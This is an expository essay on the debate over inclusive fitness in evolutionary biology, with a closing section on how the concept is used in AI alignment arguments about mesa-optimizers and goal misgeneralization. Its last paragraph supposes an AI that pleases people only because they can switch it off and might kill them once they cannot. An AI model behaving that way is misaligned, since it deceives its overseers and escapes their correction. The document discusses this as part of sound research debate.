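If a = 4 and r = 0.5, this is 1/6. The average number of offspring would be highest at 3/8, and an organism's own expected number is highest at zero. The function log(1 − z) + 0.5 × log(1 + 4z) peaks at 1/6, but neither logarithm corresponds to anything an organism produces or gives to others. Organisms can be said to maximize this function, but saying so does not help explain their behaviour. With additive effects, the corresponding function is the benefit to the partner, weighted by relatedness, minus the cost.

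Five years later, in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?* (2019), Lehmann and Rousset took a more favourable view after separating a claim about alleles from one about individuals. They modelled groups linked by migration, whose members may belong to different classes, such as queens and workers. They considered uninvadable populations, in which every possible mutant dies out.

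Their first result holds for selection of any strength. In an uninvadable population, the carriers of an allele in each class have the highest inclusive fitness possible, given what the rest of the population does. But the costs and benefits in this measure are regression slopes, like those in the general version of Hamilton's rule. When the helping gene in the example is rare, the slopes are about 0.87 for the cost and 2.33 for the benefit, so 0.5 × 2.33 − 0.87 gives about 0.3, the correct figure. The slopes include the synergy that carriers gain by meeting other carriers. How often they meet depends on births, deaths and migration in earlier generations, so the measure is a property of the allele, not of any individual carrier. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that one can rewrite any symmetric game as an additive one without altering the course of selection, but this result has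 the same difficulty, because the rewritten payoffs change with the frequency of the behaviour.

The second result is about individuals and requires weak selection. A mutant with a very small effect hardly changes who its carriers live with or how closely they are related, so one can treat these as given. Lehmann and Rousset show that each individual then appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, if all the others do too. They still calculate the costs and benefits in this individual measure by regression on an imaginary allele, and they concede that some readers may find this a stretch. The model also omits animals that recognize kin by genetic cues, and complicated strategies such as helping one's mother while she lives and one's siblings after her death.

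Lehmann and Rousset defend using an approximation by pointing out that Newtonian mechanics, which is also only approximately true, was good enough to land people on the Moon. The comparison is too favourable to inclusive fitness, because engineers can calculate how far Newton's laws will be wrong for a given spacecraft, whereas biologists seldom know how large the mutations behind a social behaviour were.

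Their analysis also changes how to read field tests of Hamilton's rule. In a 2014 survey of such tests, Andrew Bourke found only a weak tendency for rb to exceed c. Lehmann and Rousset argue that biologists should expect this near an evolutionary equilibrium, where slightly more or less helping makes no difference to inclusive fitness. To gauge how much kin selection matters, biologists should measure rb, the part of the effect that comes through relatives. The argument removes an apparent difficulty for the theory but offers only weak support for it, because imprecise measurements of small effects would also tend to scatter around zero.

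### Levin and Grafen's extension

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reply that Okasha and Martens did not test inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, because their weighted sum includes all of the partner's offspring. Levin and Grafen propose counting only the difference the organism makes, compared with what would have happened if it had behaved like the rest of the population. This also clarifies Hamilton's instruction to strip away the effects of the social environment.

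The correction matters for the definition but does not change which behaviour is best. Among the non-helpers in the example, the weighted sum is 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 without helping and 3.8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.3 with it. On Levin and Grafen's measure, the figures are 5 and 3.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.8. Helping lowers both measures by the same amount, 0.2, because the new measure only subtracts from the weighted sum an amount that does not depend on what the organism does.

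In their second step, which is the important one, Levin and Grafen assume that organisms can mix any two possible behaviours in any proportion. The value of this assumption is clearest when synergy is negative. Suppose b = 3 and d = −1, with c and r as before. An agent among non-helpers should help, since 0.5 × 3 − 1.2 = 0.3. But a rare gene for always helping has a net effect of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and disappears. If no other mutation is possible, the population remains in a state where nobody is maximizing inclusive fitness. However, a gene for helping a tenth of the time has a net effect of 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025, so it spreads if it arises. When mixtures are available, a population can resist every mutant only if its members are already maximizing inclusive fitness.

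The converse does not follow. In the original example, non-helpers maximize inclusive fitness, yet a gene for always helping still invades, whether or not mixtures are available. To rule out this invasion, one must also assume that mutants depart from the usual behaviour only rarely. Levin and Grafen think this is normal because most behaviour is conditional. A mutation might affect what an animal does only in some unusual situation, which its relatives will seldom face at the same moment. They acknowledge that part of this argument is intuition, and that their models cover only organisms with a single copy of each gene.

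Their other argument is that inclusive fitness is easier to estimate in the field. Suppose uninvolved animals have 5 offspring, animals that helped a sibling have 4, and animals that received help have 8. A field biologist can estimate that c = 1 and b = 3, and conclude that selection favours helping because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1. To reach the same conclusion from average offspring number, the biologist would have to know which recipients carry the gene for helping, and usually nobody does. This explains why field biologists prefer inclusive fitness, even though average offspring number gives the right answer in more models. But as *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* admits, biologists use maximization of inclusive fitness as a working hypothesis and can rarely test whether animals achieve it. The method's successes show that the hypothesis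 is useful, but not how close organisms come to the maximum.

### How large were the steps?

All these defences assume that mutants differ only slightly from the rest of the population. Critics see this assumption as convenient, but *The inclusive fitness controversy*, by Birch, replies that it was part of Hamilton's view of evolution from the start. Hamilton followed Fisher in thinking that complex adaptations arise through many small changes. Fisher had an independent argument for this, which compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focusing knob. A tiny turn has nearly an even chance of improving the image, but a large one will probably make it worse, because even in the right direction it may go too far. Fisher showed that the chance of improvement falls even faster with size when a mutation affects many traits at once.

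Inclusive fitness has an advantage as a standard of improvement across such a series of small changes. Birch imagines a species that first becomes better at feeding itself, then gives more help to relatives, and finally gives the same help while losing fewer offspring of its own. Each change raises the inclusive fitness of the animal that makes it, but the second lowers its number of offspring, so offspring number could not serve as the standard throughout.

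Fisher's argument concerns which mutations are likely to be improvements, but the mutations that spread are a different set. Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance often eliminates beneficial mutations with small effects before they become common. H. Allen Orr later combined the two ideas and found that a population far from its optimum tends to take large steps first and smaller ones as it gets closer. Inclusive fitness should therefore be a better guide to how selection refines a social behaviour than to how the behaviour began.

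The approximation sometimes holds under stronger selection. *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry* analyzes species whose young stay at home and help. Its conclusions, derived by assuming weak selection, also held in simulations without that assumption. The origin of eusociality is a harder case. Di Pietro and colleagues' work on paper wasps points to positive synergy and a large mutation, the same two features as in the worked example. If eusociality began this way, an inclusive fitness calculation for a daughter in a solitary species could have shown a net loss from staying, even though a gene that made most of its carriers stay would have spread.

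## 2019 to 2026: folk inclusive fitness and the defence of Hamilton's definition

In 2019 Fromhage and Jennions, in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, proposed bringing back the definition of inclusive fitness that Grafen had rejected in 1982 for counting offspring more than once. They called it "folk inclusive fitness" because textbooks and many field biologists still use it. An animal's folk inclusive fitness is the number of its own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, plus its effects on the number of its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Fromhage and Jennions agreed with Hamilton's defenders that organisms look designed to maximize a single quantity, and with the critics that Hamilton's quantity is a meaningful property of an organism only under narrow conditions. They thought the folk measure would work under much broader conditions.

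### A breeder that cannot breed alone

Their main example is a species that can raise young only in pairs, with one breeder and one helper. One animal chooses its role, and its partner has to take the other. The breeder has two offspring. If the partners are full siblings, the chooser should clearly breed, because two offspring of its own carry more copies of its genes than two nieces or nephews, which are equivalent to 2 × 1/2 = 1 offspring.

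Hamilton's definition seems to imply the opposite. A breeder would have no offspring without its helper, so both of its offspring are due to its social environment. Excluding them leaves the breeder with an inclusive fitness of 0, while a helper has 1. Biologists call this Creel's paradox. Jennions gave a real example in the University of Jyväskylä's *Organisms aim to maximise inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019), saying that a queen bee's body and behaviour "cannot be understood in isolation from the help provided by her workers".

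The paradox arises because the effects are not additive. In Hamilton's model, a neighbour's help adds the same number of offspring whatever the recipient does, so subtracting it does not change which behaviour is best. In the breeding pair, help adds two offspring if the recipient breeds and none if it does not, so subtracting it removes the whole advantage of breeding.

Fromhage and Jennions considered two ways around this. Some theorists say that an individual's inclusive fitness is undefined when effects are not additive, which gives up the idea that organisms maximize it. Others calculate only the effect of a particular gene or trait. This predicts selection well, but which offspring must be stripped depends on the trait, so the organism as a whole has no single total.

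### The strategic reference gene

Fromhage and Jennions began by asking which genes have lasting effects, rather than which genes spread. A segregation distorter, for example, is a gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm, so it can become more common even if the carrier has fewer offspring as a result. Most of the carrier's other genes then leave fewer copies, so mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress the distorter tend to spread. In 1977 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members unite against anyone who harms the rest. Fromhage and Jennions concluded that, in the long run, evolution builds organisms that serve the interest of most of their genes.

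To measure this interest, they imagined a "strategic reference gene" that the organism carries but few others in the population do. The gene passes to offspring by the ordinary rules of inheritance and is expressed in few or none of its carriers (low penetrance). Such a gene works like a label that shows how well an organism passes on its genes in general.

Suppose an animal has four offspring and enables its full sibling to raise two more than the sibling otherwise would. Each of the animal's offspring has a 1/2 chance of carrying the reference gene, and each of the sibling's has a 1/4 chance. The animal is therefore responsible for 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 2.5 copies on average. Its folk inclusive fitness is 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 5, twice the number of copies, so whatever maximizes one maximizes the other. All four of its own offspring count, even if helpers raised some of them, because each is equally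 likely to carry the gene.

### Changing one animal at a time

The double counting that Grafen objected to arises because an allele for helping usually acts in an animal and its siblings at the same time. Fromhage and Jennions call this tendency the "mirror effect".

Their remedy is a counterfactual comparison, like a controlled experiment. One asks what the animal's folk inclusive fitness would be if it alone behaved differently and everyone else behaved as before. Suppose that the animal receives help worth b with probability f. Its folk inclusive fitness is then

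with helping: baseline − c + rb + fb

without helping: baseline + fb.

The help it receives is the same in both cases and cancels, leaving rb − c, as in Hamilton's rule. In the breeding pair, the same comparison gives 2 for breeding and 1 for helping, which is sensible.

The mirror effect can also determine which genes spread. Fromhage and Jennions imagined siblings for whom one-sided help lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10, while mutual help benefits neither. A rare gene that always makes its carriers help dies out, because carriers lose fitness by helping and only siblings without the gene benefit. Yet each act of one-sided help would give the helper's genes a net gain of 1/2 × 10 − 1 = 4. A gene expressed in only one carrier in a hundred can achieve this gain, because two siblings will almost never both express it. A gene that makes animals help only their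 younger siblings can achieve it too.

Fromhage and Jennions argued from this that only organisms that maximize folk inclusive fitness can be evolutionarily stable. If the members of a population were not maximizing it, some change in behaviour would increase an animal's folk inclusive fitness. A rarely expressed (low-penetrance) gene that caused this change would leave more copies of itself and spread, so the population could not resist every mutant, as stability requires. The argument requires that low-penetrance genes eventually arise for any available behaviour, but it places no limit on the size of other mutations.

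Fromhage and Jennions did not claim the converse. A gene with a large effect can still invade a population of maximizers when mutual help brings an extra benefit, as it can under Levin and Grafen's 2021 extension of Hamilton's measure.

### The simulations and later papers

Fromhage and Jennions tested the idea in simulated populations of 1,000 organisms. Siblings met in pairs. A helper lost 1 and its sibling gained 5, but when both helped, each gained 2.5 less than the sum of these effects. When alleles could only make their carriers always help or never help, the share of animals helping settled at about 20 per cent. After 400 generations, they allowed alleles that cause helping with any probability, and the share rose to about 40 per cent, the level at which no animal can increase its folk inclusive fitness by changing its behaviour. In other runs, they kept the all-or-nothing gene but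 added genes elsewhere in the genome that sometimes reversed its effect. With about five such genes for each behaviour, the population again reached about 40 per cent.

Queller had come close to this view in 1996, when he applied Hamilton's rule to the breeding pair by treating each role as controlled by a separate gene. This gave the right prediction, but he did not say what quantity the animals maximize. He refereed Fromhage and Jennions's article, and the same journal published his commentary on it, *What life is for* (2019). Wild and West cite the commentary when they describe folk inclusive fitness as a serious and unresolved challenge to Hamilton's theory.

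Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage, in *Realistic genetic architecture enables organismal adaptation as predicted under the folk definition* (2021), used simulations to compare genetic systems that were more or less suited to producing the adaptation that the folk definition predicts. They concluded that realistic systems let organisms adapt in this way.

Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024), in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, made the more philosophical argument that biologists need a concept of fitness that can serve as a standard of improvement. They argued that fitness should measure the individual's causal effects, because selection tends to shape organisms according to what individuals cause. They also offered two more cases against Hamilton's definition: a termite queen that depends on her workers, and a father who can save only one of two drowning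 children.

### Wild and West's answer

Wild and West replied in November 2026 that these objections are directed at a misreading of Hamilton. On their narrower reading of his instruction, one strips only the effects peculiar to an individual's own surroundings and keeps those of the average social environment. Inclusive fitness is then

population average + (rb − c) × (how much more the individual helps than average).

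Here b and c are the effects of a small increase in helping, starting from the average.

Wild and West illustrate this with young animals that either stay at their birthplace or leave. Suppose that half of them leave, a fifth of those that leave die on the way, and relatedness within groups is 0.2. By their formulas, an animal that leaves has 0.22 fewer offspring on average for each additional departure. The departure also reduces competition at home, which adds 0.62 offspring for those that stay, or 0.12 when weighted by relatedness. The net effect is −0.10, so selection favours less dispersal. These figures could not be calculated with all social effects removed, because the benefit of leaving depends on how much competition there normally is.

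In the first disputed choice, suppose the animal choosing in the breeding pair normally breeds, so the average is 2. If it helps instead, it loses two offspring and gains 1/2 × 2 through its sibling, which leaves 1. In the second, J. B. S. Haldane can save only one of his drowning children, either child A, whom he raised without help, or child B, whom he raised with help from others.

| Choice | All social effects stripped | Only deviations stripped | Folk inclusive fitness |
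|---|---|---|---|
| Breed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Help the partner breed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save child A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save child B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Haldane stripped out every social effect, he would save A, because B would not count as his. Under the other two measures, he has no reason to prefer either child. Wild and West reach this result by treating Haldane as an average parent up to the moment of his decision, so the help he received with B counts as part of the average environment. This is a loose use of "average", since B might exist only because Haldane had an exceptionally generous sister. A better reason is that his decision cannot change the help he has already received. Fromhage and Jennions use the same reason to treat everything before a decision as fixed.

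Wild and West ask what would happen if a termite queen and a worker exchanged roles. If a queen with help has 100 offspring and the two are related by 1/2, the queen would lose 100 offspring by becoming a worker and gain the equivalent of 50. The worker would gain 100 and lose 50. Breeding is therefore the better role, contrary to the claim that Hamilton's measure gives a queen no reason to be a queen. Wild and West estimate that in a colony with a million workers, the queen's inclusive fitness is about a million times a worker's. They admit that exchanging roles is far too large a change to be realistic, and they expect that castes evolved by small steps.

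Wild and West's reading matches how theorists have long calculated inclusive fitness in models of dispersal and sex ratios, but it matches Hamilton's wording less well, because he did not mention an average. Fromhage and Jennions had good grounds for reading him literally, but their objections do not affect the method his successors use.

### The case against the folk measure

Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness gives wrong predictions on its own. In the dispersal example, an animal that tends to leave has relatives that tend to leave too, and their departures reduce the competition it faces when it stays. The folk measure includes this benefit, which adds another 0.12 and brings the net effect to +0.02, wrongly suggesting that selection favours more dispersal. The counterfactual comparison removes the additional 0.12 and restores the correct answer. Wild and West conclude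 that using the folk measure means introducing an error and then cancelling it, so biologists might as well use Hamilton's measure from the start.

They deny that low penetrance solves the problem. Both sides have a point, because they are comparing different animals. In Grafen's case, a rare allele causes its carriers to help a full sibling, with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3. If only 1 per cent of carriers express it, carriers on average lose 0.02 offspring by helping, gain 0.015 through the sibling they help, and gain another 0.015 by being helped, compared with non-carriers. The folk total is +0.01 and the correct one is −0.005, so the error is as large relative to the effect as it would be if every carrier helped. But the animals that help lose 2, gain 1.5 through their sibling, and gain only 0.015 from being helped. Their total is −0.485, close to the correct −0.5. Low penetrance therefore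 nearly removes the error when animals that help are compared with animals that don't, as Fromhage and Jennions intended.

Wild and West also object that an organism can appear designed to maximize only what it fully controls, and it does not control the help it receives. Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this objection in a supplement of forty questions and answers, where they replied that an outcome can have several causes. If two animals must cooperate to produce ten offspring, each one's decision to cooperate makes a difference of ten. This would be a contradiction only if someone added the two figures and concluded that there were twenty offspring. By the same reasoning, each of the three ants that drag home a caterpillar can be responsible for all six extra offspring. This answer seems sufficient as long as nobody adds up the individual totals, and choosing the best behaviour for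 one animal does not require adding them.

Wild and West dispute that the folk measure is more general. They show that Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage's analysis describes every group by the population average, which is justified only under weak selection. With the same assumption, an inclusive fitness calculation gives the same prediction.

### Which differences matter?

Much of the dispute is about words. Fromhage and Jennions point out that adding or subtracting something an organism cannot influence does not change which behaviour is best. When effects are additive, the organism cannot influence any of the offspring that Hamilton subtracts, so the same behaviour is best under his measure and theirs. The two sides also agree on the outcome of the simulated game. At 40 per cent helping, the average benefit of slightly more help is 5 − 1 = 4 and the average cost is 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1/2 × 4 =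 2, Hamilton's rule predicts no further change, as does the folk measure. The figure of 20 per cent came from restricting the available mutations, not from using a different definition of fitness.

The measures can disagree about genes with large effects. The table compares them for a rare gene that makes its carriers always help a sibling, in a population where nobody else helps. The positive-synergy game is the earlier one with b = 2, c = 1.2 and d = 1, and the negative-synergy game is the simulated one.

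| | Positive synergy | Negative synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect on carriers' average number of offspring | + 0.3 | + 0.25 |
| Effect of helping on folk inclusive fitness, given the carriers' actual partners | + 0.55 | − 0.375 |
| Effect of helping on inclusive fitness, given average partners | − 0.2 | + 1.5 |

The gene spreads in both games. The folk measure predicts this correctly only in the first game, and Hamilton's measure, calculated from average surroundings, only in the second. Fromhage and Jennions accept that such genes can spread against the interest of the rest of the genome, and expect other genes to correct their effects later. Wild and West restrict their calculation to small differences. The regression form of Hamilton's rule gives the correct sign in both games, but only as a description of the gene's carriers as a group.

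Wild and West say that inclusive fitness can also handle synergy by dividing the extra benefit equally between the two partners. This works in their model, which is used to find which of two behaviours is more common in the long run when selection is weak. The two are then about equally common, and the regression formula given earlier assigns exactly half the synergy to each partner. At other frequencies the division is different, so equal shares suit this particular problem but are not a general way of dividing credit between individuals.

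The folk measure still differs from Wild and West's formula in giving a total for the whole organism rather than the effect of one trait against the population average. This matters for the philosophical question of what an organism is designed to do, but less in the field, since Fromhage and Jennions see little reason to measure folk inclusive fitness in absolute terms. They recommend changing the behaviour of one animal, comparing it with others in similar social surroundings, and recording the effects on its own and its relatives' offspring. A biologist who preferred Hamilton's measure could use the same experiment.

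### What does a colony maximize?

Treating the colony as the organism avoids the need to divide offspring between a queen and her workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, ask when this is justified. Gardner and Grafen proved in 2009 that a group can count as a maximizing agent if there is no selection within it, but they assumed its members were interchangeable. Twyman and Gardner's model has two classes, a single queen who does all the breeding and a fixed number of workers who never breed. It represents obligately eusocial species, in which an animal's caste is fixed for life early in its development.

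The proposed maximand is the colony's expected reproductive success, which is the same as the queen's. Twyman and Gardner test six links between selection and optimal behaviour, similar to those in Grafen's 2006 proof. All six hold whether the colony's characteristics depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both.

Relatedness matters when workers' genes have an influence. Suppose a gene makes workers build a better nest, so the queen has more offspring. If she is related to the workers, she is more likely than average to carry the gene, and her extra offspring make it more common. Any relatedness above zero is enough, but without it her success does not affect the gene's frequency, and selection cannot improve the nest. Twyman and Gardner think this helps explain why queens in many eusocial species later began to mate with several males. Once workers can no longer breed, lower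 relatedness does not stop the colony from being a maximizer, and a larger or more varied workforce may benefit it.

The version in which only the queen's genes count matches Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's idea of workers as robots built by the queen. It also provides the kind of proof about maximization that their 2010 article lacked. But Twyman and Gardner include it only to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic.

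Few real colonies meet the conditions of the model. Queens are known to monopolize reproduction completely only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species workers can lay eggs that become males, and ant colonies often have several queens. In these cases selection also acts within the colony, and all six links fail. The model also leaves out differences between the sexes and the unusual inheritance of ants, bees and wasps, which can set workers against their queen over how many males to raise. Twyman and Gardner warn that such a conflict could make a colony worse even at tasks where the queen and workers have the same interests.

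## Since 2007: inclusive genetic fitness in arguments about AI

An organism can be designed to maximize something without wanting to. A bird that guards its sister's nest knows nothing about relatedness, and people rarely think of their descendants when they eat something sweet. The argument about AI mentioned in the first section depends on this difference. If evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and they came to want other things, an AI may likewise come to pursue something other than its training objective. Writers on AI safety use the term IGF in several senses.

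### Executing adaptations

The distinction between design and desire comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they criticized biologists who explain a behaviour by showing that it maximizes fitness in present conditions. An organism receives its genes at conception, and those genes are the result of past selection. Current selection will affect future designs but cannot explain present ones, and an organism's behaviour is adaptive today only to the extent that today's environment resembles the ancestral one.

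Tooby and Cosmides thought that these biologists had mistaken the "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organism. The two are easy to confuse because selection resembles goal-seeking, in that it keeps whatever works, and some mechanisms in animals' brains really do seek goals, such as keeping warm. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that treating animals as fitness maximizers, as behavioural ecologists often do, can be useful, but only as a thought experiment.

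In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". They argued that if a woman salts her eggs, a biologist should ask how the human taste for salt works and how it met the body's needs in the Pleistocene, not how salting the eggs increases her fitness. They also thought it was probably impossible to build the goal of maximizing fitness into any computational system.

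Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to readers interested in AI. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay of 11 November 2007, he explained that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to scarce calories and now leads them to ice cream. He argued that nobody who set out to maximize their alleles' inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compared the taste to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the tool, so it does not change shape when someone uses it on the wrong kind of screw.

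Tooby and Cosmides later signed the 2011 letter in which Abbot and colleagues defended the view that organisms are designed to maximize inclusive fitness. This is consistent with their earlier view, because the letter concerns what adaptations are for, whereas they had been discussing what causes an individual's behaviour. A taste for sugar can make people ill today even if it is what one would expect in an ancestral animal designed to maximize its inclusive fitness. Gerald Borgia also signed the letter, although Tooby and Cosmides had listed his work in 1990 among examples of the approach they opposed.

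### From evolution to machine learning

Engineers shape a modern AI model's behaviour indirectly. They choose an objective, often a "loss function" that measures the model's errors, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly adjusts the model to improve its score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. A trained model might search through possible plans and choose among them by some standard of its own. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer.

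"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) warns that a trained system may learn a different goal from the one its engineers intended. It gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and training would reward both equally. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

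Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from outside computing. They write that, "to a first approximation", it selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that selection has built in, but humans also pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues say that humans tend not to care about their alleles' frequency in the population, which is a different quantity from inclusive fitness. They conclude that a trained model could also pursue an objective other than the one its engineers chose. But they rely little on the comparison, and write in a footnote that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They regard it mainly as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur.

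Yudkowsky relied on it much more heavily in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although evolution optimized them on a "very exact, very simple loss function". He thought this was enough to rule out any plan that assumes an AI will adopt the objective engineers train it on. Elsewhere in the list he called the objective "inclusive reproductive fitness" and "relative inclusive reproductive fitness", and said that evolution optimized humans "around this one thing and nothing else".

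Yudkowsky also used the human case to argue about timing. In his account, humans' behaviour still served fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, but contraception and much other technology then arrived too quickly for selection to respond. Similarly, he expected many of an AI's safeguards to fail at once after a sharp gain in ability.

His explanation is that an agent with a false belief makes bad predictions, so training can correct the belief. But an agent with the wrong goal, like the one that heads for red things, may do as well in training as one with the right goal. Abilities should therefore carry over to new situations better than the intended goals do. Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He replied that human evolution was the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence.

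Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made a similar argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead of its good behaviour. Apes eat because they are hungry, and they cannot reason about how eating affects their IGF. Humans can, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of IGF, and they invented condoms. Soares concluded that an AI's good behaviour in training may likewise not survive a leap in its abilities.

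In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares considered the objection that people come close enough to maximizing IGF, since many of them want children and care about them. He asked readers whether they would agree to be killed if something then used their atoms to optimize for IGF. A being whose only aim was IGF should welcome the offer, but Soares expected most people to find it abhorrent. The test shows that IGF is not people's ultimate aim, but not how far their behaviour in ordinary life departs from what would maximize it.

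In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe evolution as selecting for success in passing on genes. One of their examples is artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a taste for energy-rich food without supplying the energy. Their conclusion is the chapter's title, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

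### Copies or shares?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He took evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He estimated that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by that measure as a typical species of great ape. He added that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, one might expect to find the ruins of other civilizations whose builders had stopped reproducing. He didn't think it mattered that many people have no children, because some individuals in every species fail to reproduce.

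A commenter writing as TekhneMakre objected that selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, not their number. TekhneMakre imagined a gene, A, that gives carriers slightly more offspring than non-carriers but reduces everyone's reproduction as it becomes common. Suppose organisms reproduce by cloning, and non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring each when A is absent. Carriers always leave 0.1 more than non-carriers, and everyone's number of offspring falls by 0.5 times the share of the population that carries A.

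| Share carrying A | Carriers' offspring | Non-carriers' offspring | Average | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.16 | grows |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | stays the same |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 | shrinks |

Carriers do better than non-carriers in every row, so A spreads even when this shrinks the population. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though everyone would have more offspring if they all carried it. TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favouring greater numbers while a species still has room to grow, but that this never lasts long.

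Cannell replied that a gene like A can destroy itself in the long run, so selection between larger groups builds defences against such genes. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. The example supports TekhneMakre on this point by showing that selection within a population can reduce the number of copies.

It also weakens Cannell's claim that humans score well on any reasonable measure. If a gene's relative frequency rises, the combined frequency of its alternatives must fall by the same amount, so a whole species cannot score high or low on relative frequency. One can only ask whether particular genes gained, or whether particular people could have done more to spread theirs.

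The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre argued that people could easily increase their genes' share but rarely try. Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children use contraception. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm without pay, some of them breaking the law. He also argued that a brain running on 20 watts could not work out how every action would affect fitness. Desires that usually lead to reproduction would then be the best design available, not a failure. This is close to Tooby and Cosmides's view that no mind could have fitness as its goal, but Cannell uses it to argue that evolution succeeded.

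Cannell's optimism about AI depends on there being many AIs, none of which takes over. A large population can serve an objective well on average even if most of its members serve it badly. He compared a single AI that suddenly took control to one medieval person gaining magical power over the world. In such a world, he put the chance that humans would still do reasonably well by IGF at 50 to 90 per cent, and acknowledged that this left a high risk of disaster.

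TekhneMakre finally gave up the claim that humans are "misaligned" with evolution. Evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the distant future, so it has no aims for humans to violate. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but tries to achieve another. The warning about AI still applies, because training could produce such an agent even if the training process has no goals of its own.

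Another post on the forum, *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, suggests that relative fitness is evolution's target specifically in species that reproduce sexually. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* objects that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. TekhneMakre would answer that the argument concerns only the line of descent that led to humans. A comment, *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*, says that people who make the argument often assume IGF covers all genes for all time, and that without this assumption the human case is much weaker evidence about AI.

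### A target or a measure?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala denied that evolution optimizes for fitness. He imagined breeding peppered moths for a light colour. The gene for colour has a light and a dark allele, and moths with one of each are intermediate. He would let all the light moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones.

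| Moths | Number | Number that breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Sotala points out that the breeder is selecting for lightness, and that the fitness figures only measure how strongly. He argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. Birds favoured dark moths in sooty industrial cities, then light ones again once the air was cleaner.

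Sotala adds that selection can lower average fitness, as it does in the opening table of payoffs. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees replace bushes, but the trees produce less fruit than the bushes did because they spend so much energy on trunks. Some bacteria evolve a toxin and its antidote. Once every survivor is immune, they lose the toxin and then the antidote, which leaves them vulnerable to the toxin again. These examples are consistent with selection favouring fitter individuals, since a bush in a forest still does worse than a tree.

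Second, he argues that contraception did not turn people away from what evolution selected them to want. People have always limited the size of their families. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, generally have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. In a 2022 survey, 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority had or wanted them. Sotala concludes that evolution gave humans many desires, including a desire for children, and that people still act on them. If so, an AI that engineers train consistently on one goal should keep to it more reliably than humans keep to any of theirs.

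The evidence about foragers shows that the desire for children always competed with other concerns. But foragers' choices may not have reduced their fitness, because parents who cannot feed another child may leave more descendants by not raising it.

### The argument as shorthand

A commenter on Sotala's essay accepted most of its biology and called "IGF is the objective" a "somewhat sloppy shorthand", but denied that this weakens the argument about AI. The argument requires only that selection gave humans certain drives because of their effects in the ancestral environment, and that the same drives now have different effects. It doesn't matter whether one calls those effects "fitness". Similarly, an AI might please people only because they can switch it off if it doesn't, and the same drive could lead it to kill them once they no longer can.

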